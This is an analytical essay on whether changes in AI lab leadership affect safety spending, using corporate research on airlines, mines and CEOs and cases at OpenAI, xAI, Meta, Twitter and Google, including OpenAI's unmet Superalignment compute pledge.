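Airlines show a similar pattern. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 American carriers between 1957 and 1986 and found that a 7.6-percentage-point higher operating margin was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents the next year. For a carrier with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The link was clearest among smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect on accidents for the largest ones.

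Rose addressed the possibility that good managers produce both profits and safe flights by comparing each airline with its own long-run average, which removes lasting differences in management between airlines. The relationship between profits and safety got stronger. That is strong evidence against permanently bad managers as the explanation, but a change of managers could still explain the results. If an airline appointed a poor chief executive in 1970 who damaged both its profits and its maintenance, the comparison would still show low profits followed by accidents. Studies of AI labs face the reverse problem, since they would tend to attribute the effects of financial changes to the new leader.

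Evidence from mining suggests that labs may not always look after safety better in good times than in bad ones. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, used swings in world metal prices and found that when prices rose, injuries and breaches of safety rules at American mines rose substantially. When a shock increased a mine's cash flow and nothing else, injuries fell. A later version by Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025) explains that higher prices give a mine more money to spend on safety but also make every hour not spent digging more expensive.

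Madsen's study covered 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to BYU, Madsen's university, airlines were safest when their profits were well above or well below target, and the chance of an accident was 7 percent lower for every 10 percent that profits were from the target. Perhaps managers cut corners mainly when a target is just within reach.

For AI labs, this means that "effect of business" in the first section's equation can't be a single number. A large investment round gives a lab more money but no more customers, and the mining results suggest that safety teams might gain from it. A sudden rush of customers makes each engineer and chip worth more on the product side, so the safety share could fall even as the lab gets richer. A researcher who records only that revenue went up might therefore get the direction of the effect wrong.

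Injury and accident rates also measure the results of safety spending rather than the spending itself. Cohn and Wardlaw note that companies don't generally track what they spend on safety, so these studies had to infer it from those rates. At AI labs, outsiders can partly observe the safety staff but can't observe how many catastrophes they have prevented.

### Voluntary spending and the person in charge

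Corporate social responsibility may be a closer parallel to AI safety than debt or investment. It covers what a company does for its workers, neighbors or the environment beyond what the law requires. In *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes?*, Wernicke, Sajko and Boone (2022) estimated that chief executives account for about 30 percent of the variance in American companies' social responsibility ratings. They found similar results in two rating databases and across subjects as different as human rights and product quality.

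The 30 percent is the chief executives' share of the variance in the study's ratings, not the share of the budget they control. If ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points, their variance is the square of that, or 100, and the chief executives' share is 30. The square root of 30 is about 5.5, so ratings would have a standard deviation of about 5.5 points if only the choice of chief executive varied.

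The estimate of a chief executive's contribution depends heavily on the method. Wernicke and his co-authors give the example of a company with three successive chief executives, rated 5, 10 and 12. Traditional methods compare the second with the company's average of 9 and attribute 1 point to that executive. Their method compares each chief executive with the previous one, so it attributes 5 points to the second. It also adjusts for the industry's ratings each year and the company's health just before the handover, but it still generally attributes more to chief executives than traditional methods do.

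Most people judge a new head of an AI lab by comparing them with their predecessor. This is reasonable, but it can blame or credit the new leader for the effects of a shock that hit only their company after the handover. If a rival launches a better chatbot in the leader's third month and the board takes money from safety to respond, adjusting for the industry average and the company's earlier health won't fully account for the shock.

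Chance is also a problem. Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, argued that luck explains most of the apparent effect of chief executives on company performance, and Berry and Fowler had similar doubts. Wernicke and colleagues reply that social responsibility is a deliberate choice, so luck affects it much less than it affects profits. That seems right for social responsibility programs themselves, though a company's rating can still change because the rating agency has changed its mind.

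Their estimate barely changed when they looked only at exogenous transitions, whereas Fee and his co-authors had found no unusual shifts after such exits. The two findings may be compatible, because boards monitor investment and debt closely but often leave voluntary programs to the chief executive. In a 2007 United Nations survey that Wernicke and his co-authors cite, 71 percent of companies put the chief executive in charge of social responsibility strategy. Where a lab's safety work is mostly voluntary, its leader may have similar freedom. This is the best reason in the corporate research to expect leaders' beliefs to affect safety budgets, but it is an argument by analogy, and none of these studies measured what the executives believed.

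### Fidji Simo's illness

Fidji Simo's departure in 2026 is the closest OpenAI has come to a leadership change independent of business conditions. Simo ran the company's product and business side until illness forced her out. *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI's number two job* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes her as effectively second in command to Sam Altman. She went on medical leave in April after a relapse of postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome, a chronic condition that affects heart rate, blood flow and energy. On July 9 she announced that she would not return to the post and would become a part-time adviser.

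The timing seems mostly unrelated to business. Simo received her diagnosis in 2019, about six years before she joined OpenAI. *OpenAI's Fidji Simo Steps Down While Battling Chronic Illness* (Ray, 2026) quotes her statement that recovery would be "much longer and more complex than I had anticipated". But *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (Axios, 2026) reports that she told staff in an April note that she had put off medical tests and new treatments so as not to miss a day of work, and had "pushed a little too far". How hard an executive works depends partly on what competitors are doing, so business pressure could have brought the relapse forward even if it didn't cause the illness.

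The right date for a before-and-after comparison is April, when Greg Brockman took over her product teams. By July, the company had already been running without her for three months.

She did not directly control the safety budget. When OpenAI hired her, it published a message in which Altman said that Research, Compute and Safety Systems would continue to report to him (OpenAI, 2025). In July 2026, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told the safety teams that they would now report to Mia Glaese, according to The Next Web.

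She did have some indirect influence. The finance chief reported to her, according to InternetUA's *Друга генеральна директорка OpenAI йде з компанії* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on Wall Street Journal reporting. In March she had also told staff not to be "distracted by side quests". Such an instruction can affect what research managers feel able to ask for, but giving it is very different from deciding how many safety researchers to employ.

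Any difference in beliefs between the old and new leaders is hard to define, because OpenAI divided Simo's work among Brockman, strategy chief Jason Kwon and finance chief Sarah Friar. A researcher would need statements about catastrophic risk that all four made before April, and a way to combine the three successors' views. Simo was best known at OpenAI for products, including advertising in ChatGPT and a service for health questions.

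Much else happened at OpenAI at the same time. The April memo also moved Brad Lightcap out of the role of chief operating officer, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026) linked the changes to a possible stock market listing that year. InternetUA reports that by July, ChatGPT's growth had slowed and OpenAI was trying to catch up with Anthropic in sales to businesses. OpenAI merged safety and research under Glaese in the same month that Simo resigned, and by August Business Insider had counted twelve executive departures that year, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

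**Did anyone measure safety effort the same way before and after?** Olson's count dates from March 2026, just before the leave, so it is ideally timed as a baseline. But nobody else can repeat it for a later month without knowing Olson's method.

Simo's exit is therefore well timed for this test but poorly suited to it in nearly every other way. It can't show how her beliefs, or her successors', affected safety work. It might still serve as a kind of placebo, because Altman controlled safety funding before, during and after her leave. If OpenAI's safety share fell sharply between April and the end of the year anyway, the more likely causes would be the coming listing, the reorganization or Altman's own decisions. If that fall was about as large as those that followed the exits of leaders who did run safety teams, there would be less reason to blame the earlier falls on the change of leader.

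Axios reported that Kate Rouch, OpenAI's chief marketing officer, stepped down in April 2026 to recover from cancer. Her reason, like Simo's, was medical and clearly personal, but her job had even less to do with safety research than Simo's.

### Greg Yang and xAI

In January 2026 Greg Yang, a co-founder of Elon Musk's company xAI, stepped down after a diagnosis of Lyme disease and became an informal adviser. Bloomberg's *xAI Co-Founder Yang Leaves Musk's Startup After Lyme Diagnosis* (2026) reports that Yang thought he had probably caught the disease long before, and that he said the symptoms became noticeable only after he "pushed [himself] hard building xAI". The reservation about Simo's timing also applies to Yang. Both of these prominent medical exits involved overwork, so researchers probably shouldn't treat illness in this industry as entirely independent of competition.

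The exit seems reasonably exogenous, but there is no good reason to think it changed who controlled safety resources. Fortune (2026) reports that a different co-founder, Jimmy Ba, led research and safety at xAI. The company also had only two or three safety staff by Olson's count, so a single resignation would have cut the total by a third or a half, whoever was in charge.

Ba's departure would be more informative than Yang's if it had come at a quieter time. Ba announced it on February 10, three weeks after Yang's exit and a day after the exit of Tony Wu, who had led xAI's reasoning team. Half of the company's 12 founders had now left, and Musk was planning to list SpaceX on the stock market. Ba thanked Musk and gave no medical reason for leaving. With so many people leaving at once, a researcher would need to know why each of them left before attributing any later change in xAI's safety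 work to Ba's departure.

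## Meta, Twitter and Google during the advertising slowdown and after ChatGPT

Between June 2022 and April 2024, Meta, Twitter and Google all closed or moved teams that worked on the harms of AI. Meta kept the same chief executive, Twitter got a new owner, and Google put one person in charge of two previously separate research groups. All three companies made most of their money from advertising, which slumped for part of that time.

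In July 2022 Meta announced its first year-on-year fall in quarterly revenue since it went public in 2012, according to Axios' *Meta posts its first-ever quarterly revenue decline* (2022). Mobile World Live reported that Google's parent company, Alphabet, sold $59 billion of advertising in the fourth quarter of 2022, 4 percent less than a year earlier, and that its net income fell from $20.6 billion to $13.6 billion. Chief executive Sundar Pichai blamed cautious customers and exchange rates. Meta and Snap also reported lower revenue that quarter, according to BNN Bloomberg (2023). VentureBeat reported that Meta laid off 11,000 people, 13 percent of its staff, in November 2022. In January 2023 Google announced 12,000 job cuts, about 6 percent of its workforce, according to Silicon UK's *Alphabet Earnings Miss Expectations, As YouTube Declines*.

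Unlike the advertising slowdown, ChatGPT's launch on November 30, 2022 threatened Google's future sales but had little effect on its current ones, so a researcher who looked only at revenue figures would miss it. Kahn (2023), in *Inside Google's scramble to reinvent its $160 billion search business*, reported that Google's share of the search market had risen slightly by the following July, to 93.1 percent. But search brought in about 60 percent of Alphabet's revenue, and investors could imagine chatbots replacing it. Alphabet's shares fell 12 percent in the five weeks after the launch.

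### Product ethics and catastrophic risk

Most of the teams that these companies broke up worked on product ethics rather than catastrophic risk. Meta's Responsible AI team tried to reduce bias in the company's models, according to *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*, and checked, for example, whether the training data was diverse enough, according to Startup Daily's *Not responsible*. Twitter's ethics researchers found evidence of racial bias in an automatic photo-cropping tool, which the company then stopped using. Researchers who work on catastrophic risk study questions such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or could escape its developers' control.

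Some product ethics work prevents serious harm and so belongs in a lab's safety allocation. But researchers need to count it separately from work on catastrophic risk, because a leader's views on catastrophe are a poor guide to how they will treat a product ethics team. A leader can fear human extinction and still think bias audits are a waste of money, or value the audits without fearing extinction.

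Here is how the three cases do on the five questions.

| Question | Meta, 2022–2023 | Twitter, 2022 | Google, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the old and new leaders differ in their stated beliefs about catastrophe? | No, the chief executive stayed | Unclear | Unclear |
| Did the leader control the budget? | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Was the timing unrelated to business? | No change at the top | No | No |
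| Did nothing else happen in the window? | No | No | No |
| Did anyone measure safety effort the same way before and after? | No | No | For one team |

### Meta: cuts under the same leader

On June 2, 2022, Meta (2022) announced that it would split up its central AI organization and move most of it into its product groups. Responsible AI joined a team called Social Impact, which made tools for nonprofits. Jerome Pesenti, the head of AI, had designed the new structure and left the company that month. Pesenti's job largely disappeared along with the central organization, so researchers have no direct successor whose beliefs they could compare with Pesenti's.

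The slump probably didn't cause this reorganization. Meta announced it eight weeks before the bad results, after Pesenti had spent several months on the plan. First-quarter revenue had still grown by about 7 percent, although profit had already dropped by about a fifth (both calculated from Meta's half-year figures). Axios' *Meta reorganization aims to decentralize Facebook's AI efforts* (2022) also reports that the move had nothing to do with chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg, who had announced her own exit a day earlier.

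Meta's closure of its Responsible Innovation team in September looks more like a result of the slump. The team's roughly two dozen engineers and ethics specialists looked for possible harms in new products. *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022) connects the closure to cost-cutting and recalls Mark Zuckerberg's warning in July that teams were "going to shrink". Meta said it would reassign most of the members but didn't promise all of them a job.

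Zvika Krieger had led the team until earlier that year, according to Engadget's *Meta dissolves team responsible for discovering 'potential harms to society'*. Krieger also blamed the economy, telling Vanham, Meyer and Murray (2022) that "once the belt gets tightened, there's a higher bar" for showing that such teams make a difference (*After Facebook and Twitter layoffs, dozens of companies, including Warby Parker*). Krieger pointed out that Meta still employed thousands of people to work on privacy, hate speech and misinformation, because nobody wants to use a toxic platform.

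Meta can't have closed the team mainly for the money, though. The team made up about one in 3,500 of Meta's 83,553 employees at the end of June. If each member cost $500,000 a year, a generous guess, firing the whole team would have saved $12 million a year. Meta expected to spend at least $85 billion that year. The slump may well have led managers to rank their teams more strictly, as Krieger suggested, but it didn't force them to rank this one near the bottom.

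Nor did the squeeze come entirely from outside. Meta's *Announces Plans for Chief Financial Officer Transition and Chief Strategy Officer Appointment* (2022) contains the accounts for the second quarter:

| | Second quarter of 2021 | Second quarter of 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $29.08 billion | $28.82 billion | −$0.26 billion |
| Costs | $16.71 billion | $20.46 billion | +$3.75 billion |
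| Operating profit | $12.37 billion | $8.36 billion | −$4.01 billion |

Higher costs account for almost 94 percent of the fall in Meta's operating profit. Without the change in exchange rates, revenue would have risen by 3 percent. The market was weak, with the average price of an ad down 14 percent, and faster sales growth would have paid for some of the extra spending. But Zuckerberg and other managers had chosen to increase staff by 32 percent in a year and to fund a virtual reality division that lost $2.8 billion in that quarter. Recording the whole drop in profit as an outside shock would leave out the leader's part in it.

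The November layoffs also hit other kinds of research. VentureBeat reports that Meta laid off an entire 50-person group called Probability, which worked on machine-learning infrastructure and had no particular connection to ethics.

A year later, in November 2023, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team. Reuters (2023) reported that most members would move to generative AI and some to AI infrastructure, and that Meta wanted them closer to the development of its main products. Competition in generative AI explains the timing better than falling sales, since Meta's revenue was growing again by then. Meta had begun to release AI tools for advertisers the month before.

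TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* adds that Meta had laid off some of the team earlier in 2023. The analysts it quotes offered other explanations. The team might not have contributed enough to revenue, the move might have been part of Zuckerberg's "year of efficiency", or Meta might have expected new laws to make legal compliance more pressing than advice from ethicists. Microsoft had laid off its whole ethics and society team in March 2023, also without changing its chief executive.

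Companies make cuts like these without a new leader, so a similar cut soon after a leadership change elsewhere is weak evidence against the new leader. Zuckerberg stayed in charge through Meta's bidding for researchers in 2025, so Meta's case can't show what another chief executive would have done in the same slump. Someone else might have kept the ethics teams and spent a little less on virtual reality.

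### Twitter: an owner who helped to cause the shock

Twitter was not an AI lab, but it had a respected machine-learning ethics team. Elon Musk completed his purchase of the company in late October 2022, and about a week later it began laying off around half of its roughly 7,500 employees. Kristian Lum, a researcher on the ethics team, wrote that Twitter had laid off everyone on the team except one person (quoted in Gizmodo, 2022). The company also laid off its human rights team.

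The loss of Twitter's ethics and human rights teams is only mild evidence that their subject mattered in the layoffs. If Twitter had picked employees by coin toss, a team of ten would have had about a 1 percent chance of keeping one member or none, which makes the ethics cut look deliberate. But companies often close whole teams at once. If Twitter had instead tossed a coin for each team, the ethics team would have had an even chance of being closed, and there would have been a one in four chance of losing both teams. A list of every team's losses would be much better evidence of whether Musk singled out the ethics team.

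Rumman Chowdhury, who led the ethics team, thought that ideology played a part in the cut. In comments that the Berkman Klein Center (2023) republished, Chowdhury complained that people mistook such work for part of a "woke liberal agenda" when it was scientific. If Musk saw the work that way, then a political belief contributed to the cut, rather than a belief about catastrophe. Musk had publicly called AI a "fundamental risk" to the existence of human civilization, according to IBTimes UK's *Google's head of artificial intelligence is not concerned*. Twitter still cut the team under him, so leaders with that fear do not always protect teams with "ethics" in their name.

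The date of the change is also hard to fix. Musk agreed to buy Twitter in April 2022. *'This isn't how I imagined leaving'* (Taylor, 2022) reported that in May, while Parag Agrawal was still chief executive, the company froze hiring and replaced senior executives. If managers stopped hiring because they expected a new owner, some of that owner's effect came before the takeover, and a March baseline would be safer than a September one, which would already include that effect.

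General Motors paused its advertising on Twitter within a day or so of Musk's takeover, and other large companies followed. Musk wrote on November 4 that Twitter had suffered "a massive drop in revenue", which he blamed on activists pressuring advertisers. The following July, he put the fall in advertising revenue at about 50 percent.

This loss can't be the main reason for the layoffs, because Musk had considered cutting as much as 75 percent of the staff before the deal closed, according to a Washington Post report that Gizmodo cites. The layoffs probably caused some of the loss. Advertisers worried that Musk would loosen the rules on what people could post, and firing the staff who handled abuse and human rights gave them more reason to worry.

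In most of the cases so far, a researcher would want to estimate how much of a cut came from business conditions and subtract it, leaving the leader's share. At Twitter that would be a mistake. Suppose a company has 40 people working on safety and ethics and loses 30 of them after a takeover, for these reasons:

| Reason for the job losses | Jobs |
|---|---|
| A slump across the whole advertising industry | 4 |
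| The new owner thinks the work is pointless | 10 |
| Advertisers leave because of the new owner, and the company runs short of money | 16 |

If the researcher subtracts every job lost to falling revenue, the new owner appears to have caused 10 job losses. But without the takeover, the advertisers who left would have stayed and only 4 people would have lost their jobs, so the takeover caused 26 of the 30 job losses. Statisticians call this error post-treatment bias, because the researcher has adjusted for something that the treatment (here, the new owner) caused.

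The remedy is to subtract only the part of the shock that would have happened anyway. Competitors' results can give a rough estimate of its size. Google's advertising sales fell by 4 percent in the last quarter of 2022, while Musk put Twitter's decline at about 50 percent, so nearly all of Twitter's loss seems specific to Twitter. The comparison is loose because the two figures cover different periods and Google sells a different kind of advertising, but a more careful comparison would have to give a very different result to change the conclusion.

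In the example, 26 is the figure to use for predicting the effect of a similar takeover. The number of jobs lost directly because of the owner's opinion of the work is 10, but finding it requires records of why each job was cut, since revenue figures alone aren't enough to separate the second row from the third. Neither number measures the effect of the owner's beliefs about AI catastrophe.

### Google: one shock behind the merger and the rush to ship

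Google had a chatbot, LaMDA, before ChatGPT came out, but Kahn reports that Google held it back because its answers could be wrong, biased or disturbing. Pichai gave a similar account in 2025, saying that Google would probably have launched a chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" if OpenAI had not done so first (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*). But Google also had a commercial reason to wait, because a chatbot that answers a question directly leaves less room for ads. Its caution before November 2022 therefore isn't good evidence of its leaders' beliefs either.

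In December 2022 Grant and Metz reported in the New York Times that Google's management had declared a "code red". Pichai later denied declaring one, but said he had asked teams to "move with urgency". According to Grant and Metz, Google reassigned people from its research division, its Trust and Safety department and elsewhere to build AI products until a conference in May. In February it announced its chatbot, Bard. A contract worker who rated Bard's answers told the Washington Post that they sometimes had only five minutes to check a detailed reply on a complicated subject.

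On April 20, 2023, Google merged DeepMind, its London lab, with Google Brain, a research group in California, and made Demis Hassabis chief executive of the combined lab, Google DeepMind. (Hassabis became its chair in 2026, according to Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.) Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, became chief scientist. Google called this an "elevated role", but two insiders told Alba and Love (2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain*) that Dean would leave management and no longer oversee large teams.

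Pichai said the merger would "significantly accelerate" Google's progress. In a note to staff that Google DeepMind (2023) published, Hassabis promised to build AI "safely and responsibly" and called for "greater speed". ChatGPT probably wasn't the only reason for the merger, since Alphabet had announced in February that it would change how it reported DeepMind's finances because the lab was working increasingly with the rest of the company (Alphabet's *2022 Q4 Earnings Call*). But competition clearly made the merger more urgent. It also put pressure on staff to release products quickly, whoever ran the lab. Bloomberg reported Google workers' complaints that the company was compromising on misinformation and other harms to catch up, but this was the day before the merger, so the merger can't have been the cause.

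Hassabis and Dean are hard to compare on catastrophic risk. Before the merger, Hassabis warned against moving fast and breaking things in a January 2023 interview with Time. In May he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI, but this was a month after the merger, so it doesn't count as a belief stated before the change. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, also signed the statement and still defended it three years later in an interview with Fortune (2026). Dean seems to have said much less in public about catastrophe. John Giannandrea, who ran AI at Google before Dean, thought fears of an AI apocalypse were unfounded, according to IBTimes UK, but that doesn't show what Dean thought.

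The merger also gave fewer people a new leader than it might seem. Hassabis had run DeepMind since 2010, so its safety researchers kept the same boss, while Brain's researchers got a new one. Google put Google Research, including its Responsible AI teams, under another executive, James Manyika, rather than under Hassabis or Dean.

Over the following year, the two kinds of safety work diverged. DeepMind's main team for catastrophic risk nearly doubled, growing by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent in the first part of 2024. In February 2024, Google DeepMind set up a larger safety and alignment organization with a new AGI safety team, according to WinBuzzer's *Google DeepMind Unveils New AI Safety and Alignment Organization* (2024).

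Responsible Innovation, the team that checked Google's projects against its AI principles, lost its founder and leader, Jen Gennai, in January 2024. Google moved 90 percent of the team's staff to trust and safety, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. The team belonged to Google's global affairs division, so Hassabis did not run it (OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*). In April 2024, however, Google moved the Responsible AI teams from Research to Google DeepMind to bring them closer to the people building the models (Google's *Building for our AI future*).

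Hassabis perhaps deserves some of the credit for the growth in work on catastrophic risk. The lab had gained Brain's staff and more of Google's computing power, and a chief executive who cared about the subject could assign some of those resources to safety. But the 39 percent covers all of 2023, including almost four months before the merger, and the team had worked under Hassabis all along. The team was also small, with between 30 and 50 people in 2024 depending on whom one counts, so a few hires could change the percentage substantially.

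The safety share is even less helpful because the merger changed the denominator. Suppose DeepMind had 1,000 employees, 25 of them in safety, and Brain had 1,000 employees, 5 of them in safety. DeepMind's share would fall from 2.5 percent to 1.5 percent on the day of the merger, though nobody had changed jobs. Moving the Responsible AI teams in a year later would raise the share again, with no new safety work at Google as a whole. To avoid this, a researcher would have to combine the figures for DeepMind, Brain and Google Research for the whole period.

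The baseline size of Google's AI ethics research staff is also unclear. In May 2021 Google promised to double that staff, but when Tech Brew (2022) asked a year later, the company gave few details, and a former member of its Ethical AI team said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened".

The temporary reassignments after ChatGPT could mislead a researcher too. Suppose 40 people worked on safety in November 2022, Google lent 10 of them to product teams in December, and they returned after the conference in May. A comparison of March with June would show safety staff rising by a third under Hassabis, even though those 10 people had only gone back to their old jobs. The comparison should start before ChatGPT's launch. The most useful staff records would cover the 141 days between the launch and the merger, when the shock had arrived but Dean still ran Google's research.

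## OpenAI from the Superalignment pledge to the departures of 2024

For Meta, Twitter and Google, the evidence about safety effort is mostly a list of teams that closed or moved. For OpenAI, researchers have a numerical baseline from before the leadership changed. In July 2023, four months before its board fired Sam Altman, the company promised 20 percent of its computing power to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Researchers also have sworn testimony, because Elon Musk sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission, and the case went to trial in 2026.

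| Date | Leaders and safety teams | Business |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI sets up the Superalignment team and makes the pledge | AI chips are scarce across the industry |
| November 2023 | The board fires Altman, who returns five days later; five of the six directors lose their seats | GPT-4 Turbo comes out, heavy demand forces a pause in new ChatGPT subscriptions, and staff are preparing to sell shares |
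| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike leave, and Superalignment closes | GPT-4o comes out, and its successor is in training |
| September 2024 | Technology chief Mira Murati and research chief Bob McGrew leave | OpenAI plans to change its corporate form |
| October 2024 | The AGI Readiness team closes | Investors put in $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion |

### What "20 percent" could mean

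Sutskever and Leike, who led the new team, announced the pledge in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They warned that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and might arrive within the decade, and gave themselves four years to find a way to control it. The company would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work.

Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI never told the Superalignment team how to calculate the promised 20 percent. One of Kahn's sources listed three possible readings: 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year for a total of 20 percent, or 1 or 2 percent at first with most of the commitment in the final year.

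These are very different promises. Suppose OpenAI had 10,000 chips in July 2023 and its total supply doubled every year, reaching 80,000 chips in the fourth year. We can measure computing in chip-years, where one chip-year is one chip running for a year.

| Reading of the pledge | Chips in year one | Chips in year four | Total over four years | Share of all OpenAI's computing over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
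| 20 percent each year | 2,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 chip-years | 5.3% |
| 5 percent a year | 500 | 500 | 2,000 chip-years | 1.3% |
| 1 percent for three years, then 17 percent | 100 | 1,700 | 2,000 chip-years | 1.3% |

Twenty percent each year amounts to four times as much computing as either of the others. That is still far less than a fifth of OpenAI's computing, because the promise covered only what the company had secured by July 2023. It is also unclear whether "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

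### What the team got

About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI never kept the promise. Superalignment got its chips through the ordinary budget, which the company reviewed every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity, but management routinely turned the team down. McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati was among those who made the decisions. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker put the team's share at about 1 to 2 percent in April 2026, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

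The size of the shortfall depends on how one reads the pledge. In the example above, 1 to 2 percent of the July 2023 supply is 100 to 200 chips. That is at most a tenth of what "20 percent each year" required and at most two fifths of what "5 percent a year" required, but it fully meets the first-year requirement of the back-loaded version. Old chips make the shortfall worse because each provides less computing power. If the New Yorker's figure is instead a share of OpenAI's total supply at the time, and that supply had already doubled, the team had 200 to 400 chips.

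All of Kahn's sources agreed that the team never had close to 20 percent of the July 2023 supply, so OpenAI did not honor the most generous reading of the pledge. It probably fell short of 5 percent a year as well. The back-loaded reading is harder to rule out, because OpenAI closed the team after ten months, long before the fourth year. But if OpenAI had intended to provide a large number of chips in 2026, it would have had a reason to keep the team that was going to use them.

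The pledge's wording gives OpenAI one good defense. OpenAI pledged the chips to the problem of controlling superintelligence, not to one team, and said in the announcement that it expected "many teams to contribute", so chips that other groups used on that problem would count. But without a definition from before the dispute, the company could choose afterwards which projects to include.

### Why most of the board left

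The day after Altman's firing, Fortune (2023) relayed what anonymous sources had told Bloomberg. They said AI safety was central, and that Altman and Sutskever disagreed about how quickly to sell AI products and how to protect the public. On this account, the dispute was about both beliefs and business.

Later testimony focused more on Altman's honesty. Sutskever, a director as well as chief scientist, sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying to executives and setting them against each other. Helen Toner, another director, testified to a pattern involving honesty and resistance to oversight rather than a single cause (Fortune, 2026). A third director, Tasha McCauley, described "buckets of concerns" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Sutskever also connected the complaint to safety, telling the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including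 safe AGI (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026).

The boom in OpenAI's business probably did not bring about Altman's firing by itself. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for "at least a year", which dates the idea to November 2022 or earlier. ChatGPT came out on the last day of that month. Sutskever had waited for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly" with Altman, and got one when several directors left in quick succession. Will Hurd left to run for president, which was unrelated to the boom. Reid Hoffman left because of possible conflicts with his AI investments, which the boom had plainly made more pressing.

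Investors led by Microsoft pushed for Altman's return and for a new board, according to Fortune (2023). *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* recounts that the firing also came during an employee share sale. The staff who rebelled therefore had money at stake as well as loyalties. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back.

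The board may have fired Altman for reasons largely unrelated to the market, but commercial pressure then helped remove directors who had fired him. Altman returned after five days, and the new board stayed in place. A researcher who recorded the reasons for his firing as the cause of the leadership change would be explaining his brief absence rather than the lasting change in the board.

Over the weekend, the remaining directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he was "very unhappy" about the idea and that the other directors were "a lot more supportive". He recalled that practical obstacles ended the talks very quickly.

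### What each explanation predicts

Even when events happened only once, at one company, a researcher can compare explanations by writing down what each one predicts and then checking those predictions against documents and testimony. Political scientists call this process tracing. It works best when the researcher makes the predictions before reading the evidence, because almost any document can seem to fit a favorite theory afterwards.

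Here are four explanations for why Superalignment did not get its chips.

| Explanation | When refusals happen | Who loses out | Reasons in messages from the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leaders who gained power thought the research mattered less | Mostly after November 2023 | Teams studying distant risks | The work is not worth the chips |
| Chips were scarce | From July 2023, easing as new chips arrive | Every research team | Nothing is available |
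| Products and new models came first | Around launches and large training runs | Any team not helping with them | A launch or training run needs the chips |
| The team lost its advocate | Mostly after November 2023 | Superalignment more than other teams | Nobody senior is pressing the request |

The timing of events can be evidence against scarcity as the explanation, but it can't distinguish a loss of belief from the loss of an advocate, because both explanations predict trouble after November. To distinguish them, a researcher would need to know the reasons executives gave each other for saying no.

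### Before or after November?

The refusals probably began before the board changed and got worse afterwards. Five of Kahn's sources said that access to chips deteriorated after the fight between Altman and the board, but another said the problems had existed from the beginning. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because the five did not claim that the team had ever received its 20 percent. Leike also described a decline when he left in May 2024, posting that over "the past few months" the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that the research was getting harder to do.

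The early shortfall is the most informative part. Until November 2023, Sutskever was chief scientist, a director and co-leader of the team, and had publicly warned that the problem could cause human extinction. If OpenAI was already breaking its promise by then, having a worried leader in a senior post was not enough to secure the chips. The new board could not have caused this shortfall, because it did not yet exist.

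The later decline may also have occurred because the team began asking for more chips. In December 2023 it published experiments on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, and researchers who have finished a small study usually want to run a bigger one. If the team asked for ten blocks of chips in the autumn and 20 in the spring, and got five each time, refusals would have tripled from five to 15 even though management granted the same amount. To rule this out, a researcher needs the number and size of the requests as well as the refusals.

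### The case for scarcity

Every lab wanted more chips in 2023 and 2024, and OpenAI had to divide those it had between serving customers and training new models. Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The shortage could explain why Superalignment's requests were refused, even if nobody thought its research unimportant. McGrew and Murati may have been turning down everyone, and Superalignment may have noticed its own refusals because it had been promised so much.

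This is a fairly good explanation of why flex requests failed, but a poor one of the broken pledge, because a company with few chips can still set aside 20 percent of them. Scarcity only makes doing so more painful, since each chip has other valuable uses. The pledge should also have become easier to keep as OpenAI acquired more chips, because the ones it had secured by July 2023 became a smaller part of the total, but the people who spoke to Kahn described the opposite.

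Demand for chips may have grown even faster than supply, as a defender of the scarcity view could argue. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and Morris (2024) reported two weeks later that the company was training its "next frontier model". If demand did outpace supply, the important fact is that somebody chose to put products and new models ahead of Superalignment.

### The missing advocate

Kahn's sources also offered a more political explanation, that Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence inside the company to win arguments about its chips. He never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement and had no part in directing the team, despite some reports that he was still leading it remotely. His absence would explain a sharp decline after November even if no one had changed their mind about AI risk.

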